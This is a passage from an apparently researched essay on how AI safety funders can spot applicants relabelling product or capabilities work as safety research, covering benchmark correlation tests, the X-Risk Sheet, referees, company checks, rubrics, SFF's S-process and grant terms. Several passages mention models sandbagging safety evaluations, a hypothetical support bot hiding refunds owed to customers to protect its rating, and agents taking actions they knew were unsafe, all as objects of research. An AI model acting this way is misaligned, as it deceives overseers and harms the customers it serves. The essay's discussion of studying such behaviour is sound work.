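The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work still supports using a single capabilities score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one component explained 79 per cent of the variation in scores among frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one number predicted results well, but a single score hides specialisation, and the paper noted that some models, Claude in particular, were strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

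Desai and colleagues also found that scores on safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other benchmarks on the same subject. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, and for not refusing harmless ones, measured something separate from capability.

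The finding on bias differs from the 2024 result, partly because "bias" covers different measures. BBQ, a common bias test, asks questions such as who is strong when Maria and John both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

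They also found that benchmarks on which a language model grades free-text answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. An applicant could therefore make a capability test look distinct by changing how it is graded. A funder could guard against this by including capability benchmarks with both kinds of grading in the capabilities score.

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still measure nothing new. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measured only three separate abilities. Four of the eight mainly measured how strictly a model refuses. A funder should check a proposed benchmark against existing safety benchmarks as well as capability ones.

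A funder can also ask what a useless model would score on a benchmark, which takes even less work. R-Judge, for example, tests whether a model can spot unsafe conduct in records of AI agents at work. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested.

The correlation test has limits whichever models a funder chooses. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that correlations describe the past. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety training can rise together without one causing the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic connection, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist.

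The researchers also left out diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some level of ability. Coefficient Giving has asked for such benchmarks to measure abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. A funder that ran the correlation test on those proposals would reject the work it had asked for. The test also cannot be applied to proposals for AI governance research, or to many proposals to study the inner workings of models.

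### The X-Risk Sheet

Many applicants propose a method instead of a benchmark. For a method, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend measuring how much it improves both a safety measure and general capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice unusual inputs. It tends to improve as models become more accurate, but some methods improve it with little effect on accuracy.

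They also designed the X-Risk Sheet, which has 15 items about a paper's link to existential risk. Seven require written answers, and eight are checkboxes.

- **The route to safety.** How will the work reduce existential risk? Which dangers does it reduce directly, and which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life?
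- **Robustness of the idea.** The researcher ticks a box if the result is fragile or untested on leading models, if no practical system could ever do the task much better than people, if the approach depends on human reliability, or if it trades off against capability or economic value.
- **Side effects.** How does the work improve safety more than capabilities? How might it hasten capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
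- **Signs of capabilities research.** There are boxes for work on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, for work towards general goals such as helpfulness or reasoning, for skills that general intelligence predicts in people, and for safety gains that come from advancing other capabilities.
- **Anything else.** The last item asks for clarifications and uncertainties.

The chatbot company would do poorly on the sheet. The sheet's list of general goals includes "executing clear instructions", "helpfulness" and "informativeness", which together describe most of what the company's tests check. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer settles whether work is relevant, so a ticked box is a reason for the funder to ask more questions.

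One critic compared the sheet to the safety forms that psychology students fill in before a study. In the critic's experience, most people did what they had planned anyway and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI and had decided that the work didn't really matter for alignment, but a forecasting paper from Hendrycks's group came with a completed sheet. The critic thought that researchers could come up with some remote scenario in which almost any AI paper helped, and feared that the sheets would push those with nothing to say about safety into claiming otherwise.

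Someone who worked for Hendrycks accepted that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought they would exploit vagueness and social influence more, because researchers who don't fill one in can tell each funder a different story. Those who do must either admit that the work is about capabilities or make an argument that others can attack. The same person wanted questionnaires only from people who claim to do safety research or want safety money, so that nobody else would feel pressure to invent a connection to safety.

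The examples that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in support both sides. One concerns Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. They acknowledge in the sheet that the researchers sped up a widely used piece of software to run their experiments, and that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the relevant box blank because the change was minor. A reader who looked only at the boxes would miss the speedup, but one who read the written answer could dispute the decision to leave the box blank.

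No funder appears to have made the sheet a condition of a grant. Coefficient Giving came fairly close in its 2025 call for technical safety research, where it warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the dangers described in the call. The sheet's most useful addition would be the question about how the work might speed up capabilities, since applicants have no reason to volunteer that. But a written claim only helps if somebody challenges it, and grantmakers have little time to do so. Publishing the sheets of funded projects would let outsiders challenge the claims too.

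### Would customers or investors pay for it anyway?

A funder can also ask who else would pay for the work. Customers want assistants that complete code and summarise documents well. Ren and colleagues describe the argument that "alignment" with such preferences is really "business alignment", which companies will pursue without charitable funding. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect researchers to neglect problems whose harms fall on everyone or lie far in the future, because few people would profit from solving them.

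If there is a 90 per cent chance that a company would do the work without the grant, each grant dollar buys about ten cents of extra work on average.

The chatbot company wants to extend its tests of refund answers. Wrong answers cost its customers money, and the company already runs such tests before every release. There is perhaps a 90 per cent chance that it would do the work without the grant, so the grant buys about $10,000 of extra testing.

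Another small company wants to build a public test for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. It plans to run the test on several developers' models and publish the results for free. The developers may do similar work privately, but they have little reason to pay an outsider to publish unflattering comparisons. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the work would happen anyway, a $100,000 grant buys, on average, about $80,000 of work that would not otherwise be done.

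This question identifies commercial products better than any other test, but it also flags useful research, such as the Stanford study of a new optimiser. AI companies also pay for protection against jailbreaks, which the correlation test showed to be distinct from capability. In such cases a funder can pay only for the part the market won't fund, such as publishing the data or testing a competitor's model.

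Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it a drawback when a safety method trades off strongly against economic value, because companies are unlikely to adopt such a method unless regulation forces them to. A funder who supported only work with no commercial value could therefore end up paying for methods that nobody uses.

An applicant can try to get around the question by claiming that investors refused to fund the work. The funder can ask which investors refused, when they did so, and what the company showed them. Academics are harder to assess because their alternative funding is usually another grant.

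### Calls that name the problem

Funders can also make stretching harder before anyone applies by asking for something specific. Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call listed 21 research areas, with stars for its favourites and daggers for those held to a higher bar. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest, and a separate guide gave eligibility criteria for each area. Coefficient Giving's staff admitted that they had favoured areas their evaluators already knew. That makes the list a worse guide to what matters most, but it also means someone at the funder could recognise routine work.

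Some of the criteria would exclude the chatbot company. In the guide, Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, wanted researchers to study competent violations of a model's rules, in which the model's actions serve some goal. It expected incompetent violations to disappear as developers made models more capable. A bot that misquotes the refund policy is merely incompetent, but one that hides a refund to protect its ratings might qualify.

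The UK AI Security Institute used a different criterion in a 2024 programme on systemic safety, which concerns the effects of AI on society and its infrastructure. In its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, training a model to be more factual is out of scope, while helping people to trust legitimate content when AI output is unreliable is in scope. The chatbot tests examine a model's accuracy, so the company's work would be out of scope.

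But the same document shows how a call can help a relabeller. Its examples cover ten sectors, including finance, education, transport and law, so almost any AI business can find its market there. Its sample problem statement, about people relying on legal and medical chatbots, includes a main question, a summary of the evidence and a list of gaps in existing research. The chatbot company could replace "legal and medical information" with "consumer rights", keep the structure and submit a proposal that sounds written for the call.

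Coefficient Giving's list has the same weakness. Its guide supplies key papers and sample projects for every area, so an applicant or a language model could copy its wording. The call also set no limit on expressions of interest, so an opportunistic applicant could send one for each of several areas and see which drew a reply.

It is hard to define safety work in a way that excludes capabilities work. A National Science Foundation call for research on safe learning systems ruled out proposals that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary measures such as accuracy. One reader pointed out that the wording might still allow tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

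Relabelling a project to fit a call for proposals is harder when the call specifies what the result must do. Coefficient Giving's call for better capability evaluations, for example, required new benchmarks to have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. The AI company Thinking Machines uses the same criterion in its *Safety Research Grants*, and also assesses how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety. Applicants need data to show construct validity, so copying the term from the call is not enough.

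### Specialist referees

A referee who works in the applicant's subfield can often recognise relabelled work at once. Even a scientist from a neighbouring field could tell Linch that the "new" line of research was routine. Funders should ask referees questions that need specialist knowledge, such as whether other groups already do this work, what result would surprise the referee, and who would use it.

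Names and framing can mislead referees too. Ren and colleagues complain that people label research as safety work by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. They say some of it would look like ordinary capabilities research with different authors and framing. A funder could remove the title, the introduction and the applicants' names, and ask the referee which field the remaining plan belongs to. An engineer might then classify the chatbot company's plan as product testing, even if the full application might have made it look like safety work.

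Two referees with different backgrounds would be better than one. A safety researcher can judge whether the result would matter, and a machine learning researcher who doesn't work on safety can say whether companies already do the work. Both should ask for the correlation between benchmark scores and capability rather than guess whether a benchmark tracks capability, because intuition did badly on that question in the 2024 study.

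The workload is manageable if the funder consults referees only after a first cut. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applications. If two referees spent three hours on each, they would need 606 hours in total, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. Reviewing all 800 or so applications this way would take more than two years.

Applicants can influence this test by proposing friendly referees, so the funder should choose its own. Impartial referees are hard to find in a small field, where the best-informed specialist may be the applicant's friend or competitor. Specialists may also favour their own subject, since every new grant makes it look more important.

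### Evidence of work already done

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested asking applicants for "proof of novel work" before funding them. Applicants would show that they have already done something on the problem that others haven't, such as a detailed and insightful write-up or a useful side project. The commenter reasoned that the best opportunities are often neglected ones with untested applicants, which are the hardest to evaluate and so the easiest to game.

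The proof works because it is expensive to fake. In the earlier example, relabelling gained the chatbot company $8,000 on average. If convincing original work cost at least that much to produce, relabelling would no longer be profitable, even if nobody checked for it. A sincere researcher who has been studying the problem for months has already done that work.

The test is weaker if a write-up is enough to pass it, because applicants can use a language model to produce one. Results the funder can check, such as working code or a short experiment that a referee can repeat, are better evidence. The funder also has to judge whether the work concerns the stated problem, since the chatbot company could submit years of careful, original tests that have no bearing on deception.

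Few funders go as far as the commenter wanted. *Our grantmaking process*, from ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk, says the fund favours people with a record of valuable work, especially in a related area, but is also very open to applicants with no AI safety experience who show other signs of promise. A strict rule would shut out some of these people, particularly those who can't afford to work unpaid.

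### The chatbot company's application

The company's original application fails all six tests. The table also shows the easiest way for the company to improve its chances without changing the work.

| Test | Result for the original application | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation test | 0.9 in the invented pilot | Include models trained on the refund policy |
| X-Risk Sheet | Several general goals apply, and no plausible catastrophe | Invent a remote scenario and leave boxes blank |
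| Market question | The company already runs the tests | Say that investors refused to pay |
| Narrow call | Outside both funders' criteria | Present the tests as monitoring customers' reliance on AI |
| Specialist referee | Ordinary product testing | Suggest a friendly referee |
| Earlier work | Plenty of tests, nothing on deception | Submit a generated essay about deception |

The first result is an invented example, but there is real evidence for something similar. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' scores on general knowledge tests with their success on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, and found a correlation of 0.60. The knowledge scores had no consistent relationship with two safety outcomes: avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. A model that handles refunds well may therefore just be more capable in general, rather than safer.

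Better wording could get the company past the narrow call and perhaps the sheet. The other four tests are harder to pass with wording alone if the funder picks the models and the referees, asks for evidence of the investors' refusal, and insists on a result it can check. The tests don't measure motive, so sincere founders would get the same results as founders who are pretending.

To pass honestly, the company would have to propose a different project. It could test whether its bot, after learning that refunds lower its performance rating, hides refunds that customers are owed, and whether more capable models do so more often. The result would interest safety researchers because *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on several benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Customers might pay for part of this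 work, but probably not for published results on competitors' models.

A company that did this work would no longer be relabelling, even if it had applied only for the money. But all six tests apply only to a plan or a pilot. The company could win the grant with the new proposal and then spend it on the old tests, so the funder also has to check the company itself and the terms of the grant.

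## How can a funder check the applicant and write the terms?

Checking the chatbot company helps a funder judge how likely it is to divert a grant to its old tests, and the grant terms determine what the funder can do if it does.

### Earlier grants, references and other income

An applicant's use of earlier grants is often the easiest evidence to get. Linch described a fund rejecting a promising proposal because the applicant's previous grant from the same fund had led to no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. A relabelled project rarely fails so visibly, so the funder has to check whether the earlier work addressed the problem in its proposal. The funder doesn't need a specialist to notice a mismatch if, for example, the grant was for a test of deceptive answers and the published test scores politeness.

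References are most useful when the funder picks the person and asks about facts. Linch asked an acquaintance about an applicant who was an academic in a discipline that AI safety rarely draws on. The acquaintance didn't know the exact subfield, but thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the discipline's usual standards. Linch also gives a hypothetical example of a misleading credential, in which an applicant lists papers in a field's top journals, but only people in that field know the journals are easy to get into and the best work appears in books or at conferences.

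The most useful question for detecting relabelling is probably whether the applicant was working on the problem before the funder announced money for it. A former colleague can often answer this even if they can't judge the research. A "no" is weak evidence of relabelling, since good researchers do change subject, but the funder can then ask the applicant why they changed.

A funder should also ask who else pays the people named in the budget. If the chatbot company's customers already cover the salaries of its two test engineers, a grant for those salaries frees the same amount for the product. Stanford Law School's *For-Profit Grant Funding Guidance* (2025) includes a sample list of what grantmakers look for, such as how the project will continue after the grant and whether any private gain to the company is "incidental" to the charitable purpose. A company that plans to pay for its tests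 from customer fees after the first year has a good answer on the first item, but it has also given the funder a reason to think that customers would have paid from the start.

### Company records

Company registers usually list when a business was formed and who runs it. Recent reporting on a British research agency shows that a funder or journalist can learn a lot from such dates but can also easily be misled by them.

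The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, publishes a list of its grantees. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, compared the 2026 list with company records. Of the £400m that ARIA had allocated in two years, £52m went to nine firms based in the United States and three others with American headquarters that had set up British arms very shortly before their awards. The AI business Normal Computing created its British arm three weeks before its £6m deal began. The venture capital firm Pillar VC incorporated a British subsidiary a day before it won £10.9m to run fellowships for AI researchers.

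Critics said British taxpayers were subsidising American companies, but nobody accused the firms of passing off other work as AI safety. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to the country, with contracts that ensure the benefits return there. Normal Computing said that setting up in Britain was a condition of the money, and that it had reinvested about 150 per cent of the award there. Pillar VC did not respond to the reporters.

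Normal Computing's reply explains why a funder should ask about a recent incorporation date instead of rejecting the applicant because of it. The funder's own rules can lead an applicant to form a new company, and a sincere researcher may start one because funding has finally become available. The date is more informative alongside the founders' earlier businesses. If the chatbot company's founders registered a new alignment company a week after a grant call opened, the funder should ask whether it has any staff, code or customers that the old one didn't.

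Records also help a funder judge whether a company will stay solvent until the grant ends. ARIA awarded almost £9m to Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company, in October 2024. According to Amin and Wichers, the New York Post reported in 2025 that Rain was seeking emergency financing. ARIA later ended one of the firm's two contracts. Rain did not comment to the reporters, who could not establish whether it was still trading. A company short of cash has a strong reason to move grant-funded staff to work that brings in revenue, even if its proposal was sincere.

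### What funders can tell one another

In the comments on Linch's list, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Linch replied that something similar was being prepared. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information fairly regularly for about a year.

Checking an applicant with other funders takes time. Austin Chen of Manifund thought it worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000, but said that on smaller ones each extra step delays the applicant. Manifund had consulted other funders about 2 of its first 20 or so grants. Chen noted that a fund that works in rounds can send colleagues one list of 40 names, whereas a fund that accepts applications all year has to interrupt them for each applicant.

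The harder question is what funders may pass on. Linch and the commenters agreed about some kinds of information and disagreed about others.

| Information | Linch's view | Commenters' views |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal fell below one fund's bar | Keep private | One agreed |
| A poor result that anyone can read | Let other funders judge it | One would share it if the funder had evaluated it directly |
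| A poor result that only the first funder saw | Share the judgement | One would share it; another would publish failures of large grants |
| An expert says the work is routine | Share | Two would let each funder find its own expert |
| Evidence of bad character | Share the evidence with consent, otherwise only the judgement | One would share verified problems; another would publish serious ones, such as faked data |
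| A family tragedy that delayed the work | Keep private | No objection |

The disagreement about experts matters most for relabelling, because an expert's opinion exposed the "new" line of research. Linch wanted to share such opinions because other funders may lack the time or contacts to get their own. A commenter objected that one scientist's subjective judgement would then spread through a "whisper network", with each funder treating it as settled. The commenter also pointed out that Linch's reasons for not publishing refusals, such as protecting applicants from a powerful critic, apply at least as strongly to private channels. Applicants cannot answer criticism that is kept secret from them.

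A funder could answer much of this objection by sharing the question it asked with other grantmakers, but not its verdict. For example, it could suggest that the next grantmaker ask an independent expert in the subfield whether the approach is new. That expert would have a chance to correct any mistake the first one made.

Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Linch's fund rarely gave applicants detailed reasons, and Linch once wrote fairly elaborate feedback, but others advised against sending it. Asking for consent in the application form is an easier solution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that it may show their applications to other funders who might be interested. It won't share its materials or evaluations more widely without permission, and its form asks about each applicant's preferences. A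 funder could also ask applicants who has refused the project, as one commenter proposed, and whether it may contact them. An opportunistic applicant could lie, but another funder could then disprove that specific claim.

### A scored rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each. AI safety funders have mostly lacked formal criteria that applicants can see, but rubrics are common elsewhere. In one American system for homelessness grants, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had pledged, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and the organisers published the totals.

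A safety funder might score each application from 0 to 5 on five criteria and multiply each score by a weight. The weights below add up to 20, so the maximum total is 100. The example uses invented scores to compare the chatbot company's original application with the proposal for a public test of sandbagging.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns 5 | Chatbot tests | Sandbagging test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
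| Link to a serious danger | 6 | A specific danger and a believable route to reducing it | 1 | 5 |
| Separate from general capability | 4 | Pilot data on models the funder chose | 1 | 3 |
| Needs the grant | 4 | No customer, investor or other funder would pay | 0 | 4 |
| Able to do the work | 3 | Earlier results on the same problem | 4 | 2 |
| Public benefit | 3 | Publishes the method, the data and unwelcome results | 2 | 5 |
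| **Total out of 100** | | | **28** | **79** |

An application can get a high total despite a fatal weakness. Suppose the chatbot company hires a good writer, who raises its first score from 1 to 4, and promises to publish everything, which raises the last from 2 to 5. Its total is then 24 + 4 + 0 + 12 + 15 = 55. If the funder pays for anything above 50, the company gets the grant for work its customers would have paid for. Requiring a score of at least 2 on every criterion would prevent this and still let the sandbagging proposal pass. The promise to publish should earn points only if the funder intends to put it in the contract.

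One grantmaker objected to explicit targets, arguing that grantees would game them, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings if the funder counted meetings. An advocate of rubrics replied that a funder can add a criterion for quality, and that a five-page rubric for a $1m grant leaves little worth faking. That reply is more convincing for a grant to build flats than for research, because a language model can write text that meets a criterion such as "a believable route to reducing a danger".

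Rubrics also help by making reviewers record where they think a project is strong. A reviewer charmed by the chatbot company's founders still has to score the company on "needs the grant". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a single overall score, which can't show whether they liked the people or the work. Reviewers should still be able to override the total if they explain why in writing.

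### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), by contrast, doesn't ask its reviewers to agree. It uses an "S-process" (the "S" stands for simulation), which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed together, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The 2026 rules and participants' accounts of earlier rounds describe the following steps.

1. An applicant fills in one form, which also requests a "speculation grant". This is quick money that trusted individuals, called speculators, can approve at any time of year.
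2. An application that receives a speculation grant is sure of a place in the round. Over 95 per cent of those evaluated in past rounds had one, but this says nothing about how many applicants fail to get one.
3. The funders choose "recommenders" to review the applications. The main track in 2026 had six, with $10m to $20m to allocate.
4. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest and cannot allocate money where they have one. They must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant.
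5. For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
6. The recommenders meet several times, discuss the applications they disagree about most and revise their estimates. The funders make similar estimates of how far to trust each recommender.
7. Software simulates the spending. In an earlier round, recommenders' virtual stand-ins took turns giving $1,000 to whatever each valued most at that point, until the money ran out.
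8. The funders decide whether to follow the result.

Because of the seventh step, an applicant needs one enthusiastic recommender and not a majority. Suppose five recommenders think the chatbot company's project is worthless. The sixth thinks its first dollar would do 10 units of good, with the value falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000, and has other options worth 4 units a dollar. The sixth keeps funding the company up to the amount x at which

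10 × (1 − x / 200,000) = 4

so the company gets $120,000, if the sixth recommender has that much to give. If the software had averaged the six opinions, the first dollar would have been worth about 1.7 units and the company would have got nothing. The company also gains by asking for more. If it persuades the sixth recommender that it could use $400,000, the same equation gives $240,000. A recommender from an earlier round noticed this incentive and advised applicants to ask for a lot of money.

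This design suits a funder who worries more about missing unusual good projects than about funding bad ones. It protects sincere applicants whose work most reviewers don't understand, but an opportunistic applicant only has to convince the most credulous reviewer. The discussions are the main safeguard, since five sceptical reviewers have several chances to explain their doubts to the sixth.

The process is weaker at learning from past grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, and leaves any reporting to the organisation that pays them. It also brings in new recommenders each year. A recommender reviewing the chatbot company's second application may therefore not know what happened after the first, unless a colleague remembers or the company tells them.

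### Public applications on Manifund

Manifund's public list, *Where regrantors give*, covers 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, worth $5.1m in all, an average of about $15,000 per grant. It gives the date and amount of each grant and names the person who made the decision. Many entries also give reasons.

Some of those reasons address these problems directly. Neel Nanda, who gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, wrote that it had fallen between existing funders, so "there's not adverse selection in funding this". Thomas Larsen supported a research project after asking several trusted people about the team and hearing only praise. He also added a conflict-of-interest note to a different grant. Readers can check a year later whether such judgements look sound, which they can't do with a private reference. Some entries give no reason, including one for a $30,000 grant on the list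 of largest projects.

Public applications let strangers do some of the screening. A former employee could point out that the chatbot company has run the same tests for years. But nobody has to comment, and people may hesitate to criticise an applicant by name. Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a similar platform, said most applicants she talked to wanted public feedback because funders' refusals rarely include any. Those who disliked the idea may have been less likely to talk to her.

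### Should safety funders pay companies at all?

Some people in the field think AI safety needs more companies. In 2026 two advocates of this view argued that a customer's purchase is a better test of usefulness than a grantmaker's approval, since a nonprofit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it keeps persuading funders. Investors put about $190bn into AI companies in 2025, far more than philanthropists could match. Governments can also require companies to use a safety tool that is for sale. The advocates had an interest in the question, because one was building an AI safety company and both had worked on a programme that trains founders.

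Critics reply that safety companies drift from their original purpose. One commenter thought that they "almost inevitably" end up making things worse and would hold any new one to a very high standard. Others have warned that customers care about their own immediate problems, and that a founder can easily justify each small step away from the company's purpose. People often cite OpenAI and Anthropic, but as one advocate pointed out, a few famous companies can't show how often this happens. The advocates accepted that many start-ups with a strong safety aim will move into capabilities work or more profitable markets, but thought this was sometimes good, because a company should abandon a bad idea.

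For a funder, however, a company that moves to whatever customers want has stopped doing what the grant was for. And if sales are the best evidence that a safety tool is useful, the company should seek customers and investors instead of a grant, and charity should pay only for what they won't fund. The advocates' best answer is that markets can overlook a profitable idea for years. Online payments existed in the 1990s, for example, but nobody offered developers a really convenient way to accept them until Stripe in 2010. A grant that brings a useful safety product forward by a year could be worth making, but the company would have to explain why investors haven't already paid for it.

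### Grants, loans and shares under American law

A funder can give a company a grant, which it keeps; a loan, which it must repay; or an equity investment, which it receives in exchange for part of its ownership. Companies call grants "non-dilutive" because the founders keep the same share of the company. ARIA normally takes neither shares nor intellectual property. The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides case by case whether a company gets a grant or an investment.

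Few American foundations give to companies. Stanford Law School cites a survey of 1,136 foundations that gave $984m in 2024. Of that, $51m went to organisations other than ordinary charities, including some companies. One reason is a rule called expenditure responsibility, which applies when a private foundation funds a company. *IRC Section 4945(h)*, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, lists four things the foundation must do.

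1. Before paying, it must look into the company's history, managers and practices, far enough to satisfy a reasonable person that the company will use the money properly.
2. It must get a signed promise to repay anything spent on other purposes, keep records, open the books to the foundation and stay out of lobbying and elections.
3. It must collect a report at least once a year on how the company spent the money and what progress it made.
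4. It must report the grant to the IRS, including any misuse it knows about.

A foundation that fails to meet any of these requirements owes tax on the grant. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court ruled against a foundation whose paperwork lacked the required promises. If a company misuses the money, the foundation can still comply by trying to recover it and suspending further payments.

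Foundations typically ask for more than the legal minimum. Stanford Law School tells companies to keep the grant separate from other money, record the hours staff spend on the project and return any unspent funds. Companies can use technology bought with the grant only for the purpose the foundation approved, even if it would be useful elsewhere in the business.

These rules make diversion harder but do little about relabelling. The legal test is whether the company spent the money on the stated purpose. If that purpose is "to conduct alignment evaluations", and the chatbot company spends every dollar on tests it calls alignment evaluations, it has arguably kept its promise. Protection against relabelling therefore depends on how the foundation describes the purpose.

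Rules on investments come closer to testing the substance. A program-related investment is a loan or share purchase that a foundation makes mainly to further its charitable aims. The IRS requires that the foundation would not have made the investment without its connection to those aims, and that profit is not a significant purpose. To judge whether profit is a significant purpose, it considers whether investors who only want profit would accept the same terms. The chatbot company's refund tests would probably not qualify, because an ordinary investor would fund them.

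The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* gives an example of a company that could pass. A drug company can develop a vaccine for a disease that mostly affects poor people, but investors expect too small a return. A foundation buys shares, and in exchange the company agrees to publish its research promptly and sell the vaccine at affordable prices in poor countries, though it may still charge the market price elsewhere. A safety funder could buy shares in an AI testing company on similar terms, with free public results for the most dangerous models and paid services for everyone else.

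Holding shares also gives the funder a way to respond if the company drifts from its mission. The US Treasury noted in the Federal Register (2016) that an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose, agreed at the start, can be important evidence that the purpose is genuine. A funder could require the company to buy back its shares if it stopped publishing safety results. This would work only if the company could afford the buyback, and a small shareholder has little power to force a change of direction. The IRS also counts program-related investments as grants for expenditure responsibility, so the foundation still has to do the paperwork.

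### The purpose clause, publication and staged payments

Published agreements vary greatly in how much they demand. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends funding for a company, the award goes through a related business, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which uses a short template called *Grant Funding Award*. The template has a blank for the purpose, and the company may not use the money for anything else without written consent. Another blank is for a list of reports, "if any". The template has no clause on repayment, audits or milestones, though individual agreements could add them. The main safeguards come before the award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that companies go through background checks that can take one to three months.

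With a template this short, the purpose clause has to set most of the limits on what the grantee does. "To support alignment evaluations" would let the chatbot company carry on as before. A stricter version might read: "To build and publish a test of whether customer-service bots hide refunds that customers are owed when refunds lower the bots' ratings, and to run it on five models chosen by the funder." The company could not meet these terms with its old tests, and a sincere team would lose little by agreeing to them.

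The stricter clause helps only if the company can't quietly change the method later. The U.S. Treasury's *FY2024 General Terms and Conditions* require approval for changes to the project plan, the evaluation design or the independent evaluator. A safety funder could require approval for changes to the evaluation design and the evaluator, so that a grantee couldn't swap a hard test for an easy one or replace a critical evaluator with a friendly one. Research plans need to change when an idea fails, so the funder should promise to answer requests quickly.

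Publication duties are already common. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees by default to release their intellectual property under open licences, with exceptions for work that openness would harm, such as the design of tamper-evident parts. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* provide for prompt publication of results where the project requires it, and allow a reasonable delay only to seek a patent. These duties deter a company that wants to keep the grant's output to itself, and they let outsiders see that output. They don't deter a company that is happy to publish ordinary tests for the publicity. The agreement should also cover unfavourable results, which the company has most reason to withhold.

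Staged payment changes the incentives most directly. In the earlier example, a $100,000 grant made undetected relabelling worth $8,000 more to the company than an honest application. Suppose the funder instead pays every grantee $20,000 at the start and $80,000 when a referee confirms that a pilot measures what the proposal promised. A company that relabels and always fails this check gets only the first payment. Its 15 per cent chance of $20,000 is worth $3,000, or $1,000 after the $2,000 cost of rewriting. The honest application was worth $5,000, so relabelling is now worth $4,000 less.

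That result depends on the referee. If the company has a probability p of fooling the referee, relabelling is better than honesty when

0.15 × (20,000 + 80,000 × p) − 2,000 > 5,000

which is true when p is above one third. A milestone that the company can meet by sending a progress report would have a p close to 1 and deter nobody.

The milestone should therefore concern the safety claim. For the refund project, it might be ten scenarios in which a bot could gain by hiding a refund, with a referee confirming that they work. It should not require the test to catch any bots hiding refunds, because that would reward the company for finding deception where there is none. Staging also makes hiring harder for sincere applicants. A new organisation may be unable to hire anyone on $20,000, and an academic can't employ a student for a quarter of a degree. A larger first payment would help them, but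 in this example relabelling becomes profitable again once that payment exceeds about $46,700, even if the referee can't be fooled.

Public funders have stronger formal powers. The NSF's terms for awards to small companies include sections on audits, site visits and termination. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give seven chip companies $874m, but left further checks and approvals for later and will take a minority stake. These were industrial subsidies, not AI safety grants, but a safety funder could also announce a provisional award and complete its checks before paying out any money.

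There is little evidence that funders use such powers against relabelling. Amin and Wichers report that ARIA closed a contract with Rain but don't explain why. The Mannheimer ruling penalised the foundation, not a grantee. No AI safety funder appears to have published a case of recovering money because the work didn't match the label. This might mean the problem is rare, funders settle such disputes privately, or nobody checks.

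### Payment after results

A funder can avoid the repayment problem by paying after the work is done. Manifund's list includes a small example, a $1,000 grant labelled "Retroactive" for presenting a poster at a workshop. On a larger scale, a funder could offer a prize for the best public test of deceptive behaviour.

Many applicants can't work unpaid until then, so some schemes bring in investors. The blog Astral Codex Ten announced a market for projects that its own grants programme had not funded, in a passage reprinted in Scene Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. People could buy "impact shares" whose value would depend on how a project turned out. Five funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, might later buy the shares, and any profits would go to charity. An investor who backed the chatbot company would lose the stake if the eventual buyers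 saw nothing useful in its tests, and so has a reason to question the company early.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund applies a related idea to its speculators. When a speculator approves a quick grant, the fund settles it in the next round by paying money back into that speculator's budget. This can reward good judgement without making applicants wait for their money.

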